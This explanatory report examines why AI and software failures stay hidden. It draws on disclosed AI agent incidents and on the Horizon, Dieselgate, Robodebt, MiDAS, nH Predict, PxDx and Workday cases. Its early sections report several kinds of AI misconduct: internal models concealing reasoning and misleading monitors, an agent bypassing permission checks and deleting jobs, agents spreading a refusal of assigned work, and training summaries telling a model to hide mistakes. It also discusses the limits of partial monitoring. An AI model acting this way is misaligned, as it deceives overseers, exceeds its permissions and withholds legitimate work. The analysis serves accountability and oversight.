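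However, a company can still use an unreleased model internally. Later in the year, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Shelving a release protects customers, but it also makes the model's failures hardest for outsiders to see.

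OpenAI took one step toward letting outsiders see more on November 16, when it signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The assessors will start by examining models during training and internal use.

### How far the lesson carries over to customers' agents

All of these failures reached someone else's computer systems. The victims therefore had a chance to notice, though most did not, and the developers had a reason to disclose the failures, since a victim might find out later. When an agent misreads suppliers' bids inside a manufacturer, no outsider has that chance to notice.

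The developers also had records to search, because laboratories keep detailed logs of their tests, and Anthropic had the models' full reasoning. Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's work on safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had also checked hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases at Australian sites. Such a search can't cover conversations from customers with zero-retention contracts.

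The incidents were also unusually newsworthy. A famous company's AI hacked a government website, and Infobae reports that investigators called it the first autonomous hack of its kind. Later cases will probably attract less attention, and a similar intrusion at a small retailer might attract none.

Lowenstein Sandler stresses that the July and August incidents did not occur in ordinary commercial use, according to the public accounts then available. The developers and testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so customers' agents should misbehave in this way much less often. But a lower failure rate doesn't make the remaining failures easier to see. The incidents show that private use can produce a scandal when it harms outsiders, but they are much weaker evidence that the public would hear about failures in customers' everyday work.

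### Incidents that stayed inside the laboratories

Lemieux and Abouzeid describe several failures that never left the developer's own systems and are known only because the developer published them. An Anthropic employee's agent started other agents, whose outdated instructions bypassed permission checks. One of these agents deleted other jobs, probably by accident. In an Anthropic research project, an agent declined part of its task and recorded its objection in a shared notebook. Later agents that used the notebook also declined. The project's metrics looked normal, and staff took three days to notice.

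During training at OpenAI, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol summarized their work so they could continue it later. Some summaries included instructions to conceal mistakes, which the model often followed. A monitor caught the problem six weeks later.

No customer or outside victim could have reported any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for publishing it, since the incidents are embarrassing and few people would otherwise have known about them. But outsiders can't compare these cases with the ones the companies left out.

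Criminologists call the number of unrecorded crimes the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI incidents and argue that the problem is built into the evidence, because the organization that operates an agent also controls the logs, the description of what happened and the timing of any announcement. Police can partly check their crime figures by surveying people about whether they have been victims, but nobody can run such a survey for AI failures that had no outside victim.

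In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, monitors covered only 20% of samples. If a monitor picks samples at random and recognizes the fault in every affected sample it checks, it has a 20% chance of finding a fault that occurs once and about an 89% chance of finding one that occurs ten times. Real monitors miss some faults in the samples they check, so the actual chances are lower. Partial monitoring is therefore fairly good at finding common faults but often misses rare ones, which may include some of the most serious.

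Anthropic's retrospective monitoring does not cover all of its internal use either. In September, OpenAI said it would need months to finish reviewing its records of agent activity, and that it had been notifying dozens of third parties. Outside investigators at Transluce have found activity by such agents in March, while the earliest previously known was in May. The public count of incidents from 2026 will probably keep rising for some time, even if the agents have stopped causing new ones.

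Lemieux and Abouzeid can't estimate how many incidents go unseen or undisclosed, because they studied only incidents that somebody had observed and disclosed. They also had no comparison group of runs in which agents behaved well. OpenAI likewise warns readers not to treat its published reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave. The laboratories would also have to publish how many runs they checked and how many failures their controls stopped before anyone could calculate a rate.

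## What do Post Office Horizon, Dieselgate and Robodebt show about hidden software failures?

Ordinary business software has failed in private for decades, so its failures have had more time to unfold than the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. In three of the best-known cases, the failure became public and cost somebody a great deal of money, but exposure alone rarely stopped the harm, and the suppliers kept most of their business. The obstacle to stopping the harm was different each time. British subpostmasters could see errors in the Post Office's Horizon system but couldn't prove that software had caused them. The pollution from Volkswagen's diesel cars was hidden until researchers measured their exhaust on the road. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, became a public scandal within months, but the government kept it running for almost three more years.

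### Horizon: errors that looked like theft

Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and ran the system. Horizon kept each branch's accounts, and bugs sometimes made it record more cash than the branch had received. In 2015, a screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, while the subpostmaster was confirming a transfer of £8,000. Each press of Enter recorded the transfer again. Horizon counted it four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

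Most branches belonged to self-employed subpostmasters, and the Post Office made them repay such shortfalls. It also prosecuted many of them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people faced prosecution and some 236 went to prison. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Even harm this severe didn't expose the fault, because each case looked like an ordinary theft from outside.

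How much the Post Office knew is still partly in dispute. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, evidence at the inquiry proved that both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of serious problems when they rolled out Horizon in 2000. Williams's first volume, published in July 2025, concludes more cautiously that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs and that Post Office officials should have known. His detailed account of who knew what, and when, is due in later volumes.

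Each subpostmaster saw only one branch, and many later recalled Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, told the inquiry that if staff could find no error in the system, they assumed by default that the subpostmaster had caused the loss. Amazon and Meta likewise pointed to human mistakes when their AI agents failed, though their engineers, unlike subpostmasters, did not face prison.

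The courts also presumed that Horizon worked. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule just as Horizon was reaching the branches, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless the defendant had evidence that it didn't. The best evidence was in error logs held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which defendants could hardly request if they didn't know the logs existed.

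Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health* describes how, in 2010, Ismay wrote an internal review of Horizon after his managing director asked him for reasons to trust it. He didn't investigate the alleged faults himself, and relied on assurances from Fujitsu and the Post Office's own technical staff. The Post Office considered commissioning an independent review but decided against it, partly because it expected outside firms to attach significant caveats to their conclusions, and people to keep asking questions whatever the reviewers concluded.

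### Fifteen years from the first article to the drama

Computer Weekly had published the first investigation in 2009. The Post Office went on prosecuting, but the article helped victims find one another. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, set up a campaign group the same year, and 555 people eventually joined a lawsuit. Once they could compare cases, theft became a much less plausible explanation.

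The Post Office spent £100 million defending the case. In December 2019 it agreed to pay the claimants £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Days later the judge ruled in their favor. The judge found that the original Horizon system was not "remotely" robust, criticized the 2010 version less severely, and accepted that the version in use by 2019 was much more reliable. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee is therefore slightly too broad when it says the judge found Horizon not "remotely" robust even after improvement.

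Horizon became a national scandal only in January 2024, when ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* to more than 10 million viewers. Within days the government promised a law to overturn the remaining convictions in bulk, and Parliament passed it in May. The public inquiry had been hearing evidence for two years by then, but Computer Weekly notes that the wider media first covered its sessions closely after the drama. The main facts were already available in the trade press and the judgment, but many more people cared about them in 2024. A simple chance of exposure doesn't capture that change.

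The official account of the Horizon scandal remains unfinished. The government set up the inquiry in 2020 and gave it the power to compel witnesses in June 2021, according to the inquiry's timeline (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). In July 2026, Sir Wyn Williams wrote that he was still "some months away" from finishing the other five volumes of the inquiry's report, partly because the law requires him to warn the people he criticizes and consider their replies (Williams, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The volumes were still unpublished at the end of November, when police were focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). Earlier in the year, police had said they would need 210 investigators to have their files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. They had 135 by November and will set out a new timetable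 only after the inquiry's final report.

### What Fujitsu and Horizon lost

Fujitsu has lost little British government business. A parliamentary committee found that the company had held £3.4 billion of active public contracts since 2019, including £1.4 billion awarded after the court ruling, the South China Morning Post reported. In January 2024, days after the drama, Fujitsu promised to pause bidding for work with new public customers. According to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*, the company's public sector revenue still rose 1%, to £453 million, in the year to April 2025. After inflation, that was a slight fall.

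The promise limited Fujitsu's bidding to some extent. The company told MPs in January 2026 that it had declined to bid for 49 tenders, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Director of Fujitsu relating to government contract extensions* (2026), though nobody can tell how many it would have won. None of the 49 concerned its existing contracts, which public bodies could go on extending. In November 2026 Fujitsu was still one of the government's 12 "Strategic Suppliers" in technology, according to techUK's *Only one of the government’s 12 key tech suppliers is UK-based* (2026).

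One reason is that large customers can't easily replace old systems. Fujitsu also maintains the Police National Computer, the British police database of criminal records. Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* (2026) reports that the government gave Fujitsu a contract for another year, worth £9.5 million, after asking the market for alternatives and receiving no response. The government published the award almost eight months after the work began, following a freedom-of-information request from The Register.

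Horizon is also still in use. The Post Office dropped its plan for an in-house replacement soon after November 2024, and the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* reports that keeping Fujitsu until March 2027 will cost £41 million. Post Office procurement documents allow for a further 6 to 12 months. Accenture is preparing to take over running Horizon and to build much of its replacement, with OneView Commerce and Escher supplying the rest, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. Fujitsu will therefore probably lose the contract, some 28 years after signing it.

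Fujitsu may still face a larger penalty. It has accepted a moral obligation to contribute to redress and says it will do so after the inquiry's final report, but it had paid nothing by May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. Taxpayers have borne the cost so far, with the government paying about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 Horizon claimants by September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

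Horizon had improved considerably by 2019, but its main rewrite came in 2010, before most of the publicity, so public pressure can't have been the only means of correction. Fujitsu and the Post Office could evidently fix the software in private while continuing to deny that it had harmed anyone.

### Volkswagen: cars that recognized a test

Volkswagen deliberately used software to deceive regulators. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, in which a car runs through a set pattern of speeds on rollers and nobody turns the steering wheel. During a test, the software switched on the full pollution controls. On the road it cut them back, because running them fully all the time would have used more fuel or fluid and put more strain on the parts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later estimated that the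 cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Drivers could not have noticed this. The gases are invisible at these levels, and the car performed slightly better with its controls reduced. People who lived near busy roads breathed the pollution but could not trace it to a particular car. Some engineers and managers knew. In the statement of facts filed with its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had the software designed, starting in 2006, after they realized that the engine could not meet the new American limits and still attract enough buyers.

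The researchers who exposed the cars had set out to show that diesel could be clean, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, expected American models to prove this to European regulators. It hired a team at West Virginia University to test three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Gregory Thompson and colleagues published the results in May 2014. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

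The BMW's results ruled out two innocent explanations, that the portable equipment was faulty and that no diesel car could meet the limit on the road. But the measurements couldn't show why the Volkswagens did so badly. Volkswagen told regulators the cause was technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception early in September 2015, and the EPA published its notice of violation on September 18, about 16 months after the university's report.

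Volkswagen has paid more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs, but customers punished it far less. It sold about 10.3 million vehicles worldwide in 2016, more than in 2014, and overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell 12%, from about 367,000 in 2014 to about 323,000 in 2016. That drop may overstate the loss of trust, because the company had stopped selling diesels there, which had made up roughly a fifth of its American sales.

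Almost all of the penalty therefore came from the law. The deception ended, and Volkswagen gave up diesel cars in the United States and moved heavily into electric ones. Regulators also changed the test. The European Union was already preparing on-road measurements, and in 2017 it began to require them for new types of car. This affected every manufacturer, including some that had cheated less flagrantly or had only tuned their engines to do well in the laboratory.

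### Robodebt: a scandal that didn't stop the scheme

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. The tax office held only annual figures from employers. The welfare agency's system divided each person's annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

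That calculation works only for people with steady pay. To illustrate the scheme's error with invented figures, suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefit, then claims benefit for 13 fortnights with no other income. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200, the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, even though the student owes nothing.

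Before Robodebt, staff usually asked employers for the missing details and used averages sparingly. The government tried out the new scheme in 2015 and extended it nationally in 2016. It required recipients to find payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, or never saw the letter, the government used the average. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

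Several people inside the government objected. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging would be inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the proposal put to the cabinet omitted this problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in early 2017 that the system was producing false debts. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt.

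Carney's ruling could have ended the scheme, but the tribunal does not publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have put the question before a higher body in public, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging on everyone else. An organization can therefore lose a case in private without changing anything, which is also a risk in private arbitration over AI products.

The public, unlike Carney's readers, already knew a good deal about Robodebt. Recipients, who couldn't switch to another welfare agency, complained to newspapers from December 2016, and the website #NotMyDebt collected their accounts. The national ombudsman and a Senate committee both investigated in 2017. But the government defended the scheme as a fair way to recover public money, and won re-election in May 2019 while it was still running.

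Court cases forced the government to change the scheme after publicity had failed to. Victoria Legal Aid first sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the government wiped out her debt, which let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato. The government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and a week later, on November 27, 2019, it accepted a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid. The scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government refunded about A$750 million that people had already paid, and in September 2025 it agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation.

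The government both designed and used Robodebt, so no supplier had much to lose. This resembles an AI company using its own models internally. But an AI company has customers, investors and a regulator who might object, while only voters or judges could stop the government.

### A check from Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system launched in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' reports and flagged differences as possible fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across weeks, including those when the person had not worked. If the claimant didn't answer a questionnaire, often because it had gone to an old address or an online account nobody was checking, the system could issue a fraud finding without any staff review. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount.

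Michigan later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. It had stopped making them in 2015, after claimants and a union sued, but kept using MiDAS for years with staff making the decisions. Michigan's change did not prevent Australia from extending Robodebt nationally in 2016. The 93% figure was not yet public, and Australian officials may never have heard of MiDAS. AI coding agents similarly repeated a known failure when they deleted live data at Replit, AWS and PocketOS.

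| Case | Harm began | First public evidence | What ended the harm | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999–2000 | 2009 | The Post Office stopped prosecuting by about 2015; courts and Parliament overturned convictions from 2020 | Still in use, with a replacement under way |
| Volkswagen diesels | 2008 | 2014 | Regulators withheld approval in 2015 | Withdrawn in the United States |
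| Robodebt | 2015–2016 | Late 2016 | A court case in 2019 | Averaging abandoned, debts refunded |
| MiDAS | 2013 | By 2015 | A lawsuit in 2015 | Kept, with human decisions |

The gap between public evidence and correction was shortest in Michigan and longest at the Post Office. Volkswagen needed regulators to approve its next year's cars, and they could refuse without having to persuade the public or prove intent. No authority had comparable power over Horizon.

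### Correcting for the failures nobody found

All four failures eventually came out, so we can't tell from them how many similar ones never did. The time they took to surface is also misleading, because known cases are weighted toward quick discoveries. For example, a fault that began in 2015 and takes 25 years to surface is still unknown today.

One such late discovery involved Capture, accounting software that some Post Office branches used in the 1990s, before Horizon. It also produced false shortfalls, but its victims got wide attention only after the 2024 TV drama about Horizon, around 25 years after the Post Office had stopped using Capture. Without the larger scandal, Capture's faults would probably have stayed hidden. By September 2026 the government had paid the victims over £9 million, and in October it announced an independent investigation of other software from before Horizon.

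*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, gives the best-known estimate of hidden wrongdoing by companies. It bases this estimate on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after an enormous accounting fraud. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, regulators and investors had reason to examine their accounts closely. This scrutiny made frauds that had begun before the collapse much more likely to come to light.

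Let f be the share of companies committing fraud, and d the share of those frauds that outsiders detect in normal times. The share of ordinary companies caught is f × d. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny detected every fraud among them, the share of Andersen clients caught is f. Dividing the share of ordinary companies caught by the share of Andersen clients caught gives d.

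In a made-up example, if 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of Andersen's clients were caught committing fraud, d would be a third. Dyck and colleagues used several measures of fraud and estimated d at about a third. They also estimated that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%).

If their assumptions are right, the normal detection rate is at most one third, because the scrutiny of Andersen's clients can't have found every fraud. If it found only 80% of their frauds, the normal detection rate in the invented example would fall to about 27%. But if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, that would explain some of the difference, and the true detection rate would be higher. The researchers found little evidence of this in the years before the scandal.

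The estimate suggests that for every known corporate fraud there are at least two unknown ones. Larger frauds are probably easier to find, so this doesn't imply that there are two more Dieselgates. The estimate also can't be used to work out how likely an AI failure is to be exposed. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and investors can make money by spotting a fraud in them. Hardly anyone outside a company has comparable information about its internal AI tools or a comparable motive to study it. On the other hand, fraudsters work hard to avoid detection, which could make their frauds harder to find than a model's accidental errors. The estimate is best taken as a warning that most misconduct can stay hidden even under heavy scrutiny.

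### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The most obvious difference between Volkswagen's deception and the faults of AI models is intent. Volkswagen's managers ordered the deception, so there were instructions, emails and people who could confess. Training can lead an AI model to skip tests or invent sources without anyone wanting it to, and there may be no document that describes the fault. Some models can also recognize a test, usually without an engineer having designed them to. An investigator looking for a culprit might find none and wrongly conclude that there was no fault.

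Horizon is a closer match because its faults began as errors. The dishonesty came later, once admitting a bug would also have meant admitting that innocent people had gone to prison. This suggests that private AI failures are easiest to correct early. A company that finds its fraud-detection model unreliable in the first month can easily switch it off. If it has already dismissed forty employees based on the model's output, it has a motive to insist that the model works, because admitting the fault would call those dismissals into question.

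AI models also change much faster than these systems did. The Volkswagen software stayed in hundreds of thousands of American cars, so a researcher could rent one in 2013 and another in 2015 and measure the same behavior. Claimants' experts could trace Horizon bugs through years of Fujitsu's records. A provider may retire an AI model within a year or two, and the customer's logs may be gone too. If a case moved as slowly as Horizon's, this could happen before newspapers reported it, and the victims could be left disputing a decision that nobody can reproduce.

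Replacing models quickly can help, because a new model may lack a fault that nobody reported in the old one. But it also weakens the link between a fault and its punishment. If a scandal breaks three model generations late, the public punishes whichever model the developer sells by then, which may no longer have the fault or may have a different one.

Compensation is also harder when the errors come from a language model. Robodebt applied one rule to everyone, so once the government conceded that the rule was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt based on that rule. A language model has no such rule and might misread one medical letter but summarize the next correctly, so someone would have to recheck each decision to find the people it had harmed.

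The Horizon claimants had all used the same system in Post Office branches, which is why 555 of them could bring one case. But two people harmed by the same AI model may have dealt with different companies, through products with different names, and so have no reason to look for each other.

A company that relies on one supplier for decades struggles to punish it, as the Post Office found with Fujitsu. Where several developers sell similar models, though, a dissatisfied business can switch without telling anyone why. The developer may then lose that customer while all its other customers keep using the faulty model.

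## What happens when the people affected do not know that an AI system acted?

The subpostmasters at least knew that Horizon kept their accounts. Many people harmed by an AI system never use it or hear its name. A job applicant gets a rejection email, a patient gets a letter refusing payment, and a shopper pays more than the next customer, but none of them sees what produced the decision. They may be furious with the employer, the insurer or the shop, but their anger creates no pressure to correct the AI system until somebody links it to the decision.

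### Why one case shows so little

Even a person who suspects that software made the decision can rarely prove anything from their own case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring tool passes 25% of younger applicants to the next stage but only 20% of equally qualified older ones. An older applicant who tries for ten jobs has about an 11% chance of being rejected every time. If the tool passed older applicants at the same 25% rate, the chance would be about 6%. Ten rejections are therefore weak evidence of bias, and the applicant may just as easily blame their own CV.

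Someone with the results of 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants would see that about 200 of the older applicants succeeded, compared with 250 of the younger ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But the employers and the supplier hold those results, not the applicants.

### nH Predict: a remark from a nursing home

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, helps insurers decide how long to pay for nursing-home care after a hospital stay. These insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of 6 million earlier patients, and predicts a discharge date.

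Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool for the medical news site STAT in 2023, in articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In 2019, the tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed she couldn't dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative". Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents such patients, told Ross and Herman that she often found the tool's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

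According to KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), the story began in November 2022 with a source who ran nursing homes and saw many patients. While complaining to Herman about refused payments, the source mentioned in passing that insurers attributed everything to an algorithm. After the first article appeared, current and former NaviHealth employees came forward with internal documents. Staff had targets for keeping patients' total days close to the tool's predictions, within 3% in 2022 and within 1% in 2023.

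These documents are strong evidence that managers pressed staff to follow the tool, but they don't show how many refusals were wrong. NaviHealth says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company doesn't use it to decide coverage.

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate, a figure based on how often patients won when they challenged a refusal. The complaint also alleges that only roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across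 all refusals is likely below 90%.

The main question left in the case is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and oversight, but not its source code, rules or data. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using NaviHealth and the tool in 2019. No single patient could have seen that increase. However, UnitedHealth took on NaviHealth's staff and procedures along with the software, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

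The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that members would not have paid as much for their insurance if they had known about nH Predict. The court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action when the memorandum was filed. If the argument is right, UnitedHealth kept revenue because members didn't know about nH Predict and so couldn't object to it.

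Even customers who do object may also avoid companies that did not use the AI system. Dolores Millam's insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for her care soon after the date an algorithm had predicted, which left her with a bill of almost $40,000 until a judge ruled in her favor. When her daughter turned 65, the daughter refused to buy any Medicare Advantage plan, so insurers that had never used the algorithm also lost a possible customer.

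### PxDx: a doctor's signature

Cigna's PxDx applied a list of tests and procedures that the insurer accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged claims that didn't match. PxDx was not AI in the modern sense, but it is relevant here because Cigna's customers had no more chance of noticing a simple list than a complicated model.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum revealed Cigna's PxDx system in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna had by then used it for more than a decade. The records showed that its doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had received a letter, signed by a Cigna doctor, refusing to pay for a $350 blood test. The vague wording made him suspicious, but he knew nothing about PxDx.

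Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also rejected the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Cigna came close to weighing gain against exposure in a 2014 internal presentation. It estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It acknowledged a "negative customer experience" and added the test. In another document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against Cigna puts appeals at roughly 0.2%, but the complaint against UnitedHealth gives the same number, so the figure probably isn't specific to PxDx.

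Customers learned from publicity that PxDx existed, but not whether it had handled their own claims. Three people who sued Cigna, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not establish that it had handled theirs. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted that they lacked standing to claim PxDx had refused their treatment, after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same obstacle in other cases, where insurers deny that an algorithm was involved and patients struggle to prove otherwise.

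The case continues with two named plaintiffs. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

### Workday: one supplier behind many employers

Unlike the patients, Derek Mobley could tell that one supplier was involved in many of his job rejections, because Workday runs the online application system for many employers. He still couldn't see whether its AI had assessed him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

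In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. The order concerns people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and were not recommended. Workday argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at each employer. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge replied that using one recommendation system to score and sort applicants was enough to count as a common policy at this stage. That reasoning could let applicants compare results across employers, which none of them could do alone.

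Through the lawsuit, people have also been told that an AI system may have judged them. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, gives March 7, 2026, as the deadline for applicants to join.

The public evidence of discrimination is still thin. Four other applicants declared that employers had rejected them nearly every time after hundreds of applications, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. But most online applications fail, and similar younger applicants might have been rejected as often. The central issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, is whether Workday's system disadvantages applicants over 40. Mobley still has to prove that it does. In June 2026, the judge ruled on Workday's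 latest motion to dismiss, but this was not a final ruling on the merits, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

### The Zurich experiment: nobody knew there was anything to find

Insurance customers and job applicants knew that somebody had made a decision about them, but members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, had no comparable sign that an AI system had acted. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some comments, the researchers first used a model to guess the age, gender and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts.

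The forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them afterwards, and the moderators informed members in April 2025. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had suggested that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and said nothing, but nobody exposed the comments in four months, even though the forum had a rule against undisclosed AI and its members enjoy picking arguments apart.

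The draft's other main claim is that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. This is less certain. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the paper, so it never went through peer review.

The public blamed the university and its researchers. Reddit threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Hardly anyone blamed OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models had written the comments. That was mostly fair, since the researchers chose to deceive users and, in one prompt, falsely told a model that the users had consented. But it also meant that a large scandal put little pressure on the developers to make their models refuse such work.

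### Does the law tell people?

A legal right to know that an AI system acted could make discovery in these cases depend less on luck. For a notice to make public pressure possible, it would have to reach the person affected and identify the system, and somebody would have to be able to compare cases.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule covers a customer-service chatbot but not a tool like nH Predict, which patients never talk to.

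Article 26 of the Act also requires organizations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them. Article 86 lets people who are significantly harmed by such a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and health insurance pricing, but not ordinary retail pricing. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for these uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

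Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Related articles entitle people to be told that such decisions are made and to get meaningful information about the logic behind them. A company can avoid these duties by involving a person, though a token check shouldn't be enough. PxDx would test that limit if it were used in Europe, because a doctor signed every refusal but spent about a second on each.

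The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In 2025 it ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data. Such a ruling helps an individual who already suspects that a computer was involved. Drivers for Uber and Ola got further by pooling their requests, and an Amsterdam appeal court largely sided with them in 2023.

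In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons, or explain how to get them, normally within 30 days. The lender doesn't have to name its own model, but if it relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose the credit score it used.

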